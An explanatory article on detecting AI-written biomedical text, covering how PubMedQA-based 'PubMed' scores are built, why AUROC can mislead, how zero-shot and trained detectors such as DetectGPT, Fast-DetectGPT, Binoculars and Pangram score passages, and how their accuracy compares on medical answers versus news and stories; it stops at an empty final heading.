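# Detecting AI-written abstracts and questions in the biomedical literature

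## What counts as AI-written biomedical text, and how is detection measured?

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, wrote a passage. Researchers have tested many detectors on news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and short fiction. The stakes are higher in biomedical writing because doctors act on what abstracts report, and editors have good reason to ask whether the people who ran a study also wrote its abstract. Yet detectors have often performed worse on biomedical prose than on news or stories.

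It is hard to judge how much worse from the published tables alone. The answer depends on what text was tested, which often differs from what the column heading suggests, and on what the reported score measures.

### PubMed, PubMed Central and the structured abstract

PubMed is a free index of biomedical literature that the US National Library of Medicine has run since 1996. A typical entry gives an article's title, authors, journal and abstract (a short summary of the paper), while the full article is hosted elsewhere. Its core is MEDLINE, a database covering more than 5,200 journals that an advisory committee has vetted. PubMed also includes articles still waiting for indexing, manuscripts from government-funded researchers, and some books. The library counted more than 37 million references at the end of 2023. By March 2026 the total had passed 40 million, according to *Standalone Intra-Articular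 Injections for Temporomandibular Joint Disorders* (2026), a review of jaw-joint treatments that used PubMed searches.

PubMed Central (PMC) is the National Library of Medicine's archive of full articles. It opened in 2000 with two journals and has lately grown by about a million articles a year, according to the yearly counts in the library's *About PMC*. In 2026 the library put the total at 11.8 million. The archive also holds some preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. Anyone may download certain parts of the archive in bulk for text mining, which makes it easier to count words across the literature.

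Both collections are a natural source of human-written examples because they contain decades of text from before chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022.

Many of the abstracts are structured, which means they have labelled sections, such as Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion, instead of a single unbroken paragraph. Medical journals adopted this format in the late 1980s and early 1990s to help health professionals find relevant, sound studies quickly, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Structured Abstracts*. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors now requires it for original research, systematic reviews and meta-analyses. Journals use different labels, and the National Library of Medicine maps each of the 3,032 labels on its list to background, objective, methods, results or conclusions.

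Because of those labels, a few lines of code can remove the conclusion from an abstract without analyzing its content. This was the first step in building the dataset behind most of the "PubMed" scores in the detection literature.

### What is in PubMedQA

Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, were not thinking about AI-written text at all. They wanted to test whether software could reason from a study's data to its answer. They noticed that about 760,000 articles in PubMed have a question for a title, and that about 120,000 of those also have a structured abstract. In such an article the title asks something and the conclusion, presumably, answers it. One item in the dataset comes from a 2011 paper on heart surgery:

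| Part of the item | Where it comes from | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The article's title | "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" |
| Context | The abstract without its conclusion | 221 patients had bypass surgery at one hospital; atrial fibrillation followed in 16% of the statin group and 33% of the rest |
| Long answer | The conclusion of the abstract | "Our study indicated that preoperative statin therapy seems to reduce AF development after CABG." |
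| Short answer | A label from two annotators | Yes |

(AF is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and CABG is the bypass operation.)

Two medical trainees labelled 1,000 items in this way. Another 61,200 items have no yes-or-no label. Jin and colleagues created a further 211,300 items by using rules to turn titles that were statements into questions. For example, a title reporting that some sign predicts an arrhythmia became a question about whether it does.

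The paper does not name its unit of length, but if it counts words, the long answers average 43 words in the labelled set, 46 in the unlabelled set and 41 in the artificial set. The context averages about 238. A long answer is therefore around 15% of the full abstract (context plus answer), usually a sentence or two.

Detector researchers use only the question and the long answer. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an influential early detector, used the long answers as human-written medical text and generated AI counterparts by giving a language model only the question. For news and fiction, it instead gave the model the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the human text to continue. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) kept this arrangement and labelled the results "PubMed". For its tests on ChatGPT and GPT-4, it told the model to act as a technical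 writer and answer the question directly. One question was whether an advance care planning model is feasible in community palliative care.

A "PubMed" score in a detector paper usually measures how well the program separates a biomedical paper's brief conclusion from a model's reply to that paper's title. It does not measure performance on whole abstracts, which include patient counts, doses and p-values, or on full articles. The researchers also wrote their conclusion with the results in front of them, while the model had no results to report. The two texts can therefore differ because one reports a finding and the other answers a question, regardless of who or what wrote them.

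The subject matter is also narrow. Nearly all the items concern studies of people, and few cover laboratory biology. Jin and colleagues found index terms such as "Survival Analysis" and "Prospective Studies" significantly more often in PubMedQA than in 200,000 recent PubMed articles. The dataset's human-written label is trustworthy, however, because Jin and colleagues assembled it three years before ChatGPT existed.

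Detector papers set these medical answers beside text from a handful of other sources:

- XSum is a collection of BBC news articles, first put together for research on summarising.
- WritingPrompts consists of short stories that Reddit users wrote in response to one another's prompts.
- ELI5 takes its questions and lay answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

### Generated text and edited text

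"AI-written" can mean two quite different things. In AI-generated text, a language model produced the wording from a prompt, a title or some data. In AI-edited text, a person wrote a draft and a model then polished, translated or rewrote it. The statin conclusion in the table might look like this in each version (both are illustrations, not real model output):

- **AI-edited, from the authors' own sentence:** Our findings suggest that preoperative statin therapy may reduce the incidence of AF following CABG.
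- **AI-generated, from the title alone:** Preoperative statin use may lower the incidence of atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting, although the benefit is likely to vary between patients.

The edited sentence keeps eight of the original's fourteen words and its whole claim. It describes the same patients and comes from the same researchers, who may just have wanted help with their English. The generated sentence isn't based on any study. Its claim points in the same direction as the real finding, as one would expect from a model trained on a lot of cardiology text. An editor would treat the two cases very differently, but a detector can use only the wording, which is similar in both.

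A test that gives AI-written and AI-rewritten text the same "AI" label is hard to interpret. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark that covers both, uses a separate task for each and compares each with human text.

Real documents may not fit either definition neatly, as when someone reworks a model's draft by hand. Mitchell and colleagues tried to simulate this by replacing five-word stretches of AI-generated news articles, and nearly all the detection methods gradually performed worse as the replaced share of the text grew. However, another language model wrote the replacements, so the experiment is at best a rough guide to how human rewriting affects detection.

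"AI-assisted writing" is a convenient term for both generated and edited text, in any part of a document. Researchers can study how common it is across the literature without deciding whether any single paper contains it.

### From a score to an error rate

To classify texts by their scores, someone picks a threshold and flags every text above it. The true positive rate is the share of AI-generated texts that the detector correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either, so a detector's true positive rate depends on the false positive rate its user is willing to accept.

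Researchers usually summarize this trade-off in one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI-generated text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score human texts higher than AI-generated ones.

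Ten invented texts and two invented detectors are enough to show what this number leaves out.

| Text | Written by | Score from detector A | Score from detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | AI | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | AI | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 4 | AI | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 5 | AI | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 6 | Human | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 7 | Human | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 8 | Human | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 9 | Human | 0.21 | 0.21 |
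| 10 | Human | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Five AI texts and five human texts make 25 possible pairs. Detector A gives the AI text a higher score in 21 of them. Its four mistakes all involve text 6, a human passage that outscores texts 2 to 5. Detector B also gets 21 pairs right, and its four mistakes all involve text 5, an AI passage that scores below four of the human ones. Both therefore have an AUROC of 21/25, or 0.84.

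AUROC does not show how well a detector works for an editor who will not tolerate a single false accusation. With detector A, this editor has to set the threshold above 0.91, which flags only text 1. That is a true positive rate of 20%, so detector A is nearly useless to this editor. With detector B, a threshold of 0.70 clears every human author and still catches four of the five AI texts, or 80%.

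Real detectors can have a high AUROC and still miss most AI texts at a low false positive rate. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 on a task where it caught fewer than 20% of the AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. Even two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.99 can perform very differently in use, as *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) points out. Many researchers now report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate alongside the AUROC. *ARB* uses that rate as its main measure and AUROC as a secondary one, on the grounds that false accusations do harm and may fall unfairly on non-native English speakers.

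AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, including rates that no journal would accept. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a weighted version that averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates *t*, with weights proportional to exp(−*kt*). It sets *k* to 20 ln 2, so the weight halves with every five percentage points. False positive rates below 5% then receive half of the total weight, compared with a twentieth in ordinary AUROC. On the ten texts above, the weighted measure is about 0.25 for detector A and about 0.80 for detector B, which fairly reflects how much their usefulness to the editor differs.

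Estimating a detector's performance at a low false positive rate requires many human-written texts. Bao and colleagues used 150 texts per dataset for each of their ChatGPT and GPT-4 tests. Since 1% of 150 is 1.5, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the one or two human texts that scored highest. Their detector caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a 1% false positive rate and 98% at a 10% rate. Among 10,000 human authors, the stricter setting would wrongly flag 100 and the looser one 1,000. In the same paper's comparison of news, stories and PubMedQA, only AUROC is reported for PubMedQA, the medical dataset.

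Reported improvements can also be misread. Bao and colleagues report that their method beats DetectGPT by about 75%. On ChatGPT and GPT-4 texts, the average AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.93, which closes 76% of the gap between the old score and a perfect 1.0. The gain is large, but it does not mean the detector catches 76% more AI text.

Finally, AUROC does not indicate which threshold to use. A researcher can compute AUROC afterwards, within one dataset, but a journal has to choose a threshold before the next manuscript arrives. Mitchell and colleagues found that one threshold worked reasonably well across four kinds of text when they knew which model had produced the AI passages, which an editor seldom knows.

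## How does a detector score a passage?

Detectors score a passage in two main ways. A zero-shot detector runs the passage through an ordinary language model and computes a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the words. It needs no examples of AI-generated text to learn from. A trained detector is a classifier fitted to many texts labelled human-written or AI-generated.

Zero-shot detection of AI-generated text involves two language models. The source model, such as ChatGPT, generated the text. The scoring model supplies the probabilities the detector uses, and is often a much smaller model that anyone can download. How well the detector works depends heavily on how similar the two models are.

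### Probability, rank and entropy

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software picks one. A detector uses a scoring model to run the same calculation on an existing passage, and records the probability the model gave to each token in the passage.

Suppose a passage begins "Patients in the treatment group had a" and the scoring model allows only three continuations. (A real model spreads its probabilities over tens of thousands of tokens.)

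| Next token | Probability | Log-probability | Rank | Log-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lower | 0.7 | −0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| reduced | 0.2 | −1.61 | 2 | 0.69 |
| smaller | 0.1 | −2.30 | 3 | 1.10 |

The simplest score is the average log-probability. The detector takes the natural logarithm of each token's probability and averages over the passage. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more predictable wording. Since models tend to pick probable tokens, a high average suggests that a machine wrote the passage. The subject matter also affects the average, so a sentence about a rare enzyme may be improbable whoever wrote it.

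Log-rank uses the token's place in the scoring model's list of candidates instead of its probability. The logarithm makes the step from first to second place count for far more than the step from 1,001st to 1,002nd. A low average across the passage suggests that a machine wrote it. Mitchell and colleagues found log-rank consistently better than log-probability, but it requires the full list of candidates, which commercial services do not always provide. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *DetectLLM*, used the ratio of the two measures and did slightly better. On news text from seven source models, the ratio had an average AUROC of 0.86, against 0.84 for log-rank alone.

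Entropy measures the uncertainty in the scoring model's prediction of the next token. The formula is −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the candidate tokens, which gives 0.80 in the example. Entropy would be zero if one token had all the probability. The author's choice of "lower" or "smaller" doesn't affect the entropy at that position, but it changes the context for every later position.

Machine text can have higher or lower entropy than human text, so the same entropy score can be read in opposite ways. Mitchell and colleagues tested whether machine text has lower entropy, found the opposite more often than not, and so treated high entropy as the sign of a machine. The models that generated their text were mostly older ones that simply continue a text. When Bao and colleagues applied the same rule to ChatGPT, the average AUROC was 0.27, far worse than guessing. ChatGPT's text had lower entropy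 than human text, so treating low entropy as the sign of a machine would have given 0.73.

### DetectGPT: comparing a passage with rewritten copies

DetectGPT, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, deals with the problem of subject matter by comparing a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. The copies are about the same rare enzyme, so its name should lower all their probabilities alike. The procedure is:

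1. Blank out randomly chosen two-word stretches until 15% of the words are missing.
2. Fill the gaps with T5, a language model that its developers trained for this kind of task.
3. Repeat with different gaps to get about 100 rewritten copies.
4. Compute the log-probability of the original and of every copy with the scoring model.

The score is then

*d* = (log *p*(*x*) − *m*) / *s*

where log *p*(*x*) is the log-probability of the original passage, *m* is the average log-probability of the copies and *s* is their standard deviation. Say a passage has a log-probability of −120 and its copies average −126, with a standard deviation of 3. Its score is 2, which suggests a machine. Another passage might have a log-probability of −150 and copies that average −150.5, with the same standard deviation. Its score is about 0.2, which suggests a person. (These numbers are invented.)

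Machine text is thought to sit near a local peak of the scoring model's probability, so almost any small rewrite should lower its probability. Human text need not be near a peak, so a rewrite may raise or lower its probability. Mitchell and colleagues showed that the average drop in log-probability approximates the curvature around the passage, provided the rewrites scatter evenly around the original meaning. They compared 500 news articles with texts of equal length from four models and found that the drop was consistently larger for the machine texts.

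The method works only if the rewrites are plausible. It performed poorly when Mitchell and colleagues filled the gaps with random words, presumably because nonsense lowers the probability of any passage. Larger versions of T5 gave better results, so a gap-filling model that handles medical language badly could make the score less reliable on biomedical text.

DetectGPT is also slow because the scoring model has to process every copy from the beginning. Su and colleagues reduced the number of copies needed by measuring the change in log-rank instead of log-probability. On Wikipedia passages and stories, their method with about 10 copies was as accurate as DetectGPT with about 100.

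### Fast-DetectGPT: comparing each token with its alternatives

Fast-DetectGPT, from Bao and colleagues, compares each token in the passage with other tokens that could have stood in its place, so it doesn't need altered copies of the passage. The scoring model already computes the probabilities of those alternatives when it scores the passage, so a single pass is enough.

In the example above, the expected log-probability of the next token is

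0.7 × (−0.36) + 0.2 × (−1.61) + 0.1 × (−2.30) ≈ −0.80

If the passage continues with "lower", its log-probability is −0.36, which is 0.45 above the expected value. This position adds +0.45 to the total. "Reduced" would add −0.81 and "smaller" −1.50. The detector does this at every position, adds up the differences, and divides by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce:

*d* = Σ(log *p*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / √(Σ*σ*ᵢ²)

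Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the actual token at position *i*, *μ*ᵢ is the expected log-probability there, and *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation of the log-probability, about 0.70 in the example.

When one model supplies both the probabilities and the alternatives, −*μ*ᵢ is the entropy. Fast-DetectGPT then amounts to adding log-probability and entropy, so an unlikely token lowers the score less where the scoring model's predictions were uncertain. Bao and colleagues did not expect these two old, simple measures to work so well together.

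To score above zero, a model has to pick the likelier tokens more often than their probabilities imply, and chatbots commonly do. A model that picked "lower", "reduced" and "smaller" in exact proportion to their probabilities would average zero at this position, because 70% of its choices would add 0.45 and the rest would cancel them out. Bao and colleagues ran ChatGPT at a "temperature" of 0.8, which sharpens the probabilities and would turn 70:20:10 into about 77:16:7. The average contribution would then rise to +0.11, and the score over 200 positions like this one would be about 2.2. On real news text, they found that machine passages typically scored around 3 and human ones close to 0.

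The detector's developers suspected that the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot pushes it further towards probable tokens. This would explain why the detector did better on ChatGPT (an average AUROC of 0.96) than on the older GPT-3 (0.87).

If a text leans towards likely tokens at a constant rate, its score also grows with the square root of its length, so 50 of the positions above would give a score of only 1.1. The long answers in PubMedQA are about that length.

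The gain in speed is large. On one set of news passages, DetectGPT took about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT about four minutes.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) introduces Binoculars, a detector whose score is a ratio, where Fast-DetectGPT uses a difference. It uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and a version of it tuned to follow instructions. The numerator is the passage's log-perplexity under the tuned model, which is the average log-probability without its minus sign. The denominator is the log cross-perplexity, the value to expect if the tokens came from Falcon-7B's predictions. If both models gave the three probabilities in the example, "lower" would score about 0.4 and "reduced" about 2.0. A score below the usual threshold of 0.901 suggests that a machine wrote the passage. Text that the models have memorised also scores low, so Binoculars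 flags the US Constitution, which scores 0.76.

### When the source model is unknown

In white-box detection, the detector has access to the source model and can use it as the scoring model, while in black-box detection it has to use a substitute. Journal editors are nearly always limited to black-box detection.

Papers use these terms differently. *Glimpse* (2024) calls a method white-box if it has full access to the scoring model, regardless of where the text came from. By that definition, Fast-DetectGPT is white-box even when it uses a downloaded substitute model to score text from ChatGPT. For commercial models that disclose only some of their probabilities, *Glimpse* estimates the rest so that detectors like Fast-DetectGPT can use those models for scoring.

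A substitute weakens the signal because its most probable words differ from the source model's. Suppose the source model gave "reduced" a probability of 0.7 and "lower" only 0.2. It would usually write "reduced", and the scoring model in the example would deduct 0.81 each time, counting the source model's most predictable word as evidence of a human author. Substitutes work at all because language models are trained on much the same human writing and end up with similar probabilities.

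The amount of accuracy a detector loses with a substitute model varies widely. Across news, Wikipedia passages and stories from five source models, Bao and colleagues found that switching to a substitute lowered DetectGPT's average AUROC from 0.96 to 0.87 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.99 to 0.97. But on news text from a newer model, Llama 2 13B, Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 0.93 to 0.70. They suspected that the substitute and the newer model had too little training text in common.

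A larger substitute model does not necessarily score passages better. Mitchell and colleagues tested three models in every combination of source and scorer, and the largest, GPT-J, was the weakest scorer.

### Hidden instructions

Even with the right scoring model, a detector usually doesn't have the prompt that produced the passage. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the reply puts "capybara" and "astrophysics" in the same sentence. Those words are predictable given the request but very improbable without it, so a detector based on log-probability alone would classify the reply as human-written.

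In *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024) had a chatbot summarise news articles, then scored the summaries with and without the prompt placed before them. Adding the prompt raised the AUROC of average log-probability from 0.47 to nearly 1.0, and that of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.82 to 0.96.

Those gains can't be taken at face value because Taguchi and colleagues added the prompt only to the AI texts. The prompt contained the whole article, which made the names and phrases in the summary easy to predict. A fair comparison would have given the human texts a prompt too. The lower scores are more informative because a detector usually has no prompt for either kind of text.

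In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) gave a current chat model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the opening of a human text, either alone or with an instruction such as to continue the text for about 150 words. The detectors did not receive the instruction. Across seven datasets, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.72 without the instruction and 0.52 with it, which is close to guessing.

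Wang and colleagues then tested text that five chat models had written in response to instructions, using the small Qwen3.5-2B as the scoring model. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both averaged about 0.6. The older, simpler scores did much better, with 0.77 for average log-probability and 0.81 for entropy.

In this setup, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars each use a pair of related models and compare two numbers. The first is the passage's actual improbability (its average log-probability without the minus sign). The second is the improbability expected if one of the two models had chosen the tokens. In machine text, the actual value is well below the expected one. With an instruction, the expected value fell while the actual value hardly moved, so the difference shrank.

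In an invented example, the actual value stays at 2.0 while the expected value falls from 2.6 to 2.2. The difference that Fast-DetectGPT uses drops from 0.6 to 0.2 per token. The Binoculars ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.91, just over the threshold, so Binoculars classifies the passage as human-written.

The expected value can fall because the model that supplies the alternatives becomes more certain of the next token, or because the two models agree more closely. Wang and colleagues found mainly greater certainty on Wikipedia questions and lay explanations, and mainly closer agreement on one of the news datasets. Stories were an exception, where the actual improbability rose because the hidden prompt led to more varied plots.

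Detectors that generate new text for comparison have a related difficulty. DNA-GPT has a model write new continuations of part of a passage and measures how many phrases they share with the original. Without the original prompt, the new text diverges from the passage. DNA-GPT averaged 0.45 in these tests. *DPIC* (2023) describes a possible remedy in which a language model guesses the prompt from the passage and writes a new text from that guess, which is then compared with the original.

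### RelPPR: measuring peaks in entropy

Wang and colleagues propose a different score, the relative peak prominence rate (RelPPR), which needs one scoring model and a single pass. It rests on a psycholinguistic theory that people spread information fairly evenly through their writing to make it easier to follow. A language model's uncertainty peaks at a few turning points, often words such as "however" or "thus", and the stretches in between are predictable. If so, entropy should rise and fall more sharply from token to token in machine text than in human text.

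The detector records the entropy at every position and finds the peaks, which are positions with higher entropy than both neighbours. To measure a peak's prominence, it searches left and right from the peak until it reaches a higher value or the end of the text, and finds the lowest point on each side. The prominence is the height of the peak above the higher of those two low points. The score, RelPPR, is the sum of all prominences divided by the number of tokens and then by the average entropy.

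Two invented passages of five tokens have the same average entropy but very different scores:

| Entropy at each position | Prominence of the two peaks | Average entropy | RelPPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 2.0, 0.6, 1.2, 0.2 | 1.6 and 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

The first passage would look more machine-written. In the tests on five chat models, RelPPR had the highest average AUROC of any method, 0.87.

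The theory about peaks probably explains only part of RelPPR's accuracy. Without the final division by average entropy, RelPPR scored only 0.60, while entropy alone scored 0.81. Most of its accuracy could therefore come from the low entropy of chatbot text, with the peaks adding a modest improvement. RelPPR also did little better than guessing on PubMedQA, at 0.56.

The claim that hidden instructions break two-model detectors needs a qualification too. Wang and colleagues repeated their test on OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct with nine scoring models. RelPPR came first with seven of them. With Falcon-7B, the model behind the original Binoculars, the ranking turned upside down:

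| Method | AUROC with Qwen3.5-2B as scoring model | AUROC with Falcon-7B as scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| RelPPR | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Entropy | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Average log-probability | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Binoculars | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.52 | 0.83 |

All of this text came from the same source model with the same hidden instructions, yet the collapse largely disappears with an older scoring model, so the instructions alone cannot explain it. Bao and colleagues' ChatGPT and GPT-4 passages were also responses to instructions, and Fast-DetectGPT detected them well using scoring models from 2021. The collapse also did not occur in white-box tests, where Binoculars averaged 0.90 without the instruction and RelPPR only 0.73.

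A zero-shot method and its scoring model probably have to suit each other and the text. A user who does not know which model may have written the text has no obvious way to check that they do.

### Detectors trained on labelled examples

A trained detector learns from labeled examples, without a formula for what makes text look machine-written. Its developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of general text. They change its output from predicting tokens to choosing between "human" and "AI", then adjust its weights until it labels a large set of examples correctly. This second round of training is called fine-tuning. OpenAI built an early detector this way from RoBERTa, a small language model, and millions of samples from GPT-2.

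A classifier's results depend heavily on its training examples. If all the human texts were restaurant reviews and all the AI texts were essays, the classifier could get every label right by recognising reviews. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company, Pangram Labs, tries to prevent this. For each human text, they have a language model write a "synthetic mirror" on the same topic and of the same length. If the human text is an essay, they first ask a model to suggest a title for it, then ask for a new essay with that title. They also remove giveaways such as an opening "Sure! Here is an essay".

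A mirror made from a title lacks the study's results, as do the AI answers in PubMedQA. Emi and Spero sometimes include the opening of the original text in the prompt, which brings the mirror closer to the original in style but would not supply the missing results.

The company found that adding more random examples stopped helping at about 40,000 per type of text, because most were too easy for the classifier to learn from. To find harder ones, the company ran the half-trained classifier over about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier, and collected texts that the classifier wrongly flagged as AI. It added these and new mirrors of them to the training set, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process until the classifier stopped improving. In the company's own tests on human documents held back from training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

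Critics of trained detectors usually object that they learn the peculiarities of their training data and fail on other text. Mitchell and colleagues found that OpenAI's detector matched DetectGPT on English news, did much worse on PubMedQA, and failed completely on German. A larger and more varied training set should reduce the problem. Emi and Spero tested this by leaving all email out of the training data, and still reported a false positive rate of only 0.8% on real emails.

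Trained and zero-shot detectors can also differ in what they count as AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares Binoculars with an open version of Pangram, built on the small language model Llama-3.2-3B. Each caught about 72% of the fully AI-generated texts in a standard benchmark. On texts that people wrote with a language model, Pangram caught 94% and Binoculars 34%. Neither detector's score directly identifies who wrote a text.

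Two trained detectors may also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram with GPTZero, another commercial detector. Of 500 articles that Pangram labelled as AI-generated, GPTZero labelled 108 as human-written.

Many detectors can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so they score long documents in overlapping stretches, or windows. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors on Chinese text, uses windows of 512 tokens. Each window starts 256 tokens after the start of the last for zero-shot detectors, and 410 tokens after for trained ones. In a text of 1,200 tokens, a zero-shot detector would score tokens 1–512, 257–768, 513–1,024 and finally 689–1,200, to include the ending. The document's score is the average of the four windows' scores.

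Other researchers count windows instead of averaging their scores. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses Pangram, which returns a label, an AI-assistance score and a confidence level for each window. A book's score is the percentage of its windows with any label other than "Human Written".

How a detector combines window scores can change the verdict. If four windows score 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95, their average is 0.28, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would label the document human-written. A detector that counts windows would instead report that a quarter of the document looks AI-written, which is more useful if someone generated only the discussion section of a paper. An abstract usually fits into a single window, so it gets only one score.

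## How much worse do detectors do on PubMed text than on news and stories?

Detectors usually score lower on PubMedQA than on news or stories. The gap in AUROC ranges from zero to about 0.4, depending on the detector, the source model and the text length. A few detectors have done better on the medical answers.

The safest comparisons are within a single paper, where one team ran the same detector on every kind of text. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because research teams differ in how they prepare texts, choose thresholds and split their data. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) puts 36 text detectors into one software toolkit for this reason.

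### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-3 in 2023

The most detailed early comparison comes from Bao and colleagues, who ran Fast-DetectGPT and ten other methods on text from three OpenAI models. Each test used 150 human texts and 150 AI texts. All three source models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. These are the AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT and three trained detectors, two of which are the smaller and larger versions of OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier:

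| Source model | Detector | News | Stories | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ChatGPT | GPTZero | 0.995 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| ChatGPT | RoBERTa-base | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| ChatGPT | RoBERTa-large | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | GPTZero | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | RoBERTa-base | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
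| GPT-4 | RoBERTa-large | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3 | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3 | GPTZero | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 | RoBERTa-base | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3 | RoBERTa-large | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Every detector in the table did worse on PubMedQA than on news. The difference for Fast-DetectGPT was 0.09 on ChatGPT's text, 0.06 on GPT-4's and 0.22 on GPT-3's.

The comparison with stories is less consistent. RoBERTa-large did better on medical answers than on stories when ChatGPT wrote them, and much better when GPT-4 did. GPTZero was nearly perfect on news from the two chatbots and clearly weaker on their stories and medical answers, which led Bao and colleagues to suspect that its developers had trained it mostly on news. If so, that training explains part of the gap between its news and medical results, and medical text may not be especially hard for it.

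Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. With 150 texts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.02, so repeating the test with new texts would typically give a score about 0.02 from the true value. Fast-DetectGPT's gap between news and PubMedQA is more than four standard errors of the difference on ChatGPT's text and more than six on GPT-3's, so both gaps are almost certainly real. On GPT-4's text the gap is about two standard errors, and chance could explain a good part of it.

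GPT-4 also produced exceptions. Five of the eleven methods scored higher on its medical answers than on its news:

| Method | News | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Log-rank | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| DNA-GPT | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| NPR (the log-rank version of DetectGPT) | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The first three differences could easily be due to chance. The last two are more than two standard errors, but neither method had become good at detecting AI-written medical text. DetectGPT's gap disappeared because its score on news fell from 0.84 for ChatGPT to 0.57 for GPT-4, while its score on PubMedQA fell only from 0.74 to 0.68.

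Changing the scoring model or paraphrasing the text also affected scores more on PubMedQA. When Bao and colleagues tried three scoring models on GPT-3's text, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 on news and barely changed on stories, but ranged from 0.67 to 0.76 on PubMedQA. When they paraphrased ChatGPT's texts one sentence at a time with a small model, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.96 on news, from 0.99 to 0.92 on stories, and from 0.90 to 0.72 on PubMedQA.

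### A case with no gap

DetectGPT did equally well on news and PubMedQA when Mitchell and colleagues used GPT-3 to score its own text. They ran the same test on Jurassic-2 Jumbo, a model of similar size from the company AI21 Labs, again with 150 examples of each kind:

| Detector | GPT-3, news | GPT-3, PubMedQA | Jurassic-2, news | Jurassic-2, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
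| Average log-probability | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

The gap depends partly on the detection method. On GPT-3's text, the trained detectors scored 0.21 and 0.28 lower on PubMedQA than on news, while DetectGPT scored no lower.

Access to the source model seems to have helped DetectGPT, mainly on the medical text. When Bao and colleagues later ran it on GPT-3's text with a substitute scoring model, it got 0.85 on news and 0.70 on PubMedQA. They generated their own texts, so their test doesn't perfectly match the original. Average log-probability also used GPT-3 for scoring and still did worse on PubMedQA, so access alone doesn't close the gap.

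The tie at 0.84 is also compatible with a true gap of 0.06 in either direction, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.03. On Jurassic-2's text, DetectGPT scored 0.07 lower on PubMedQA. Mitchell and colleagues themselves describe a drop on this dataset, which they suspect comes from poor rewrites of medical sentences.

### Five recent models in 2026

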